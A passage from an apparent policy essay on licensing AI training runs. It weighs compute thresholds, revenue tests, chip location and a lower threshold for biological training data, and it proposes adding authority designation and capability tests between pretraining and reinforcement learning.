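| 10^26 operations and chips at home | Run abroad; biology model | None |
| 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Start-up; biology model | None |
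| 10^26 operations or revenue above $500 million | Biology model | Small email model |
| 10^26 operations, or 10^23 with primarily biological data | None | None |

Limiting approval to particular places is worthwhile when the limit matches what a government can enforce. A country could require approval for training runs above 10^26 operations if either the chips or the developer were within its borders. This would cover domestic developers' runs abroad, which a rule based only on chip location would exclude.

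Exempting developers with low revenue removes only the start-up from the approval requirement, and its training run is half the size of the large company's. A government that wants to help small developers could instead charge them lower fees or pay for their security inspections. Using high revenue as an additional trigger for approval adds only the email model from this list.

The biological threshold classifies every model here correctly, but mainly because the list contains no harmless biology model. By the rule of thumb, training Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, took about 2.2×10^24 operations. That is more than 20 times the threshold, even though its developers had removed the most worrying viruses from the training data. A lower threshold that applied only to listed hazardous data would exempt models like Evo 2. The authority would have to keep the list of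 hazardous data current, as it does for pathogens, and inspect samples of the data because a developer could mislabel them.

Capability tests can fill some of the remaining gaps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would rate systems on several scales, including compute and tests for dangerous abilities, and classify each system by its highest result. It argues that compute "should set a floor, not a ceiling." This is safer than requiring approval only for models that exceed both a compute threshold and a test score, which would let a dangerous small model through. But someone would have to test small models to find the dangerous ones, and the law could hardly require every student who trains a model to do so.

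A training law could avoid testing everyone by combining a threshold with designation, as the AI Act does. It would require approval above 10^26 operations, or above a lower threshold for runs using listed hazardous data, and let the authority designate a smaller run if it had specific evidence. Capability tests would take place at the second gate, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. After a poor result, the authority could require stricter containment, allow less compute for the next stage, or refuse approval.
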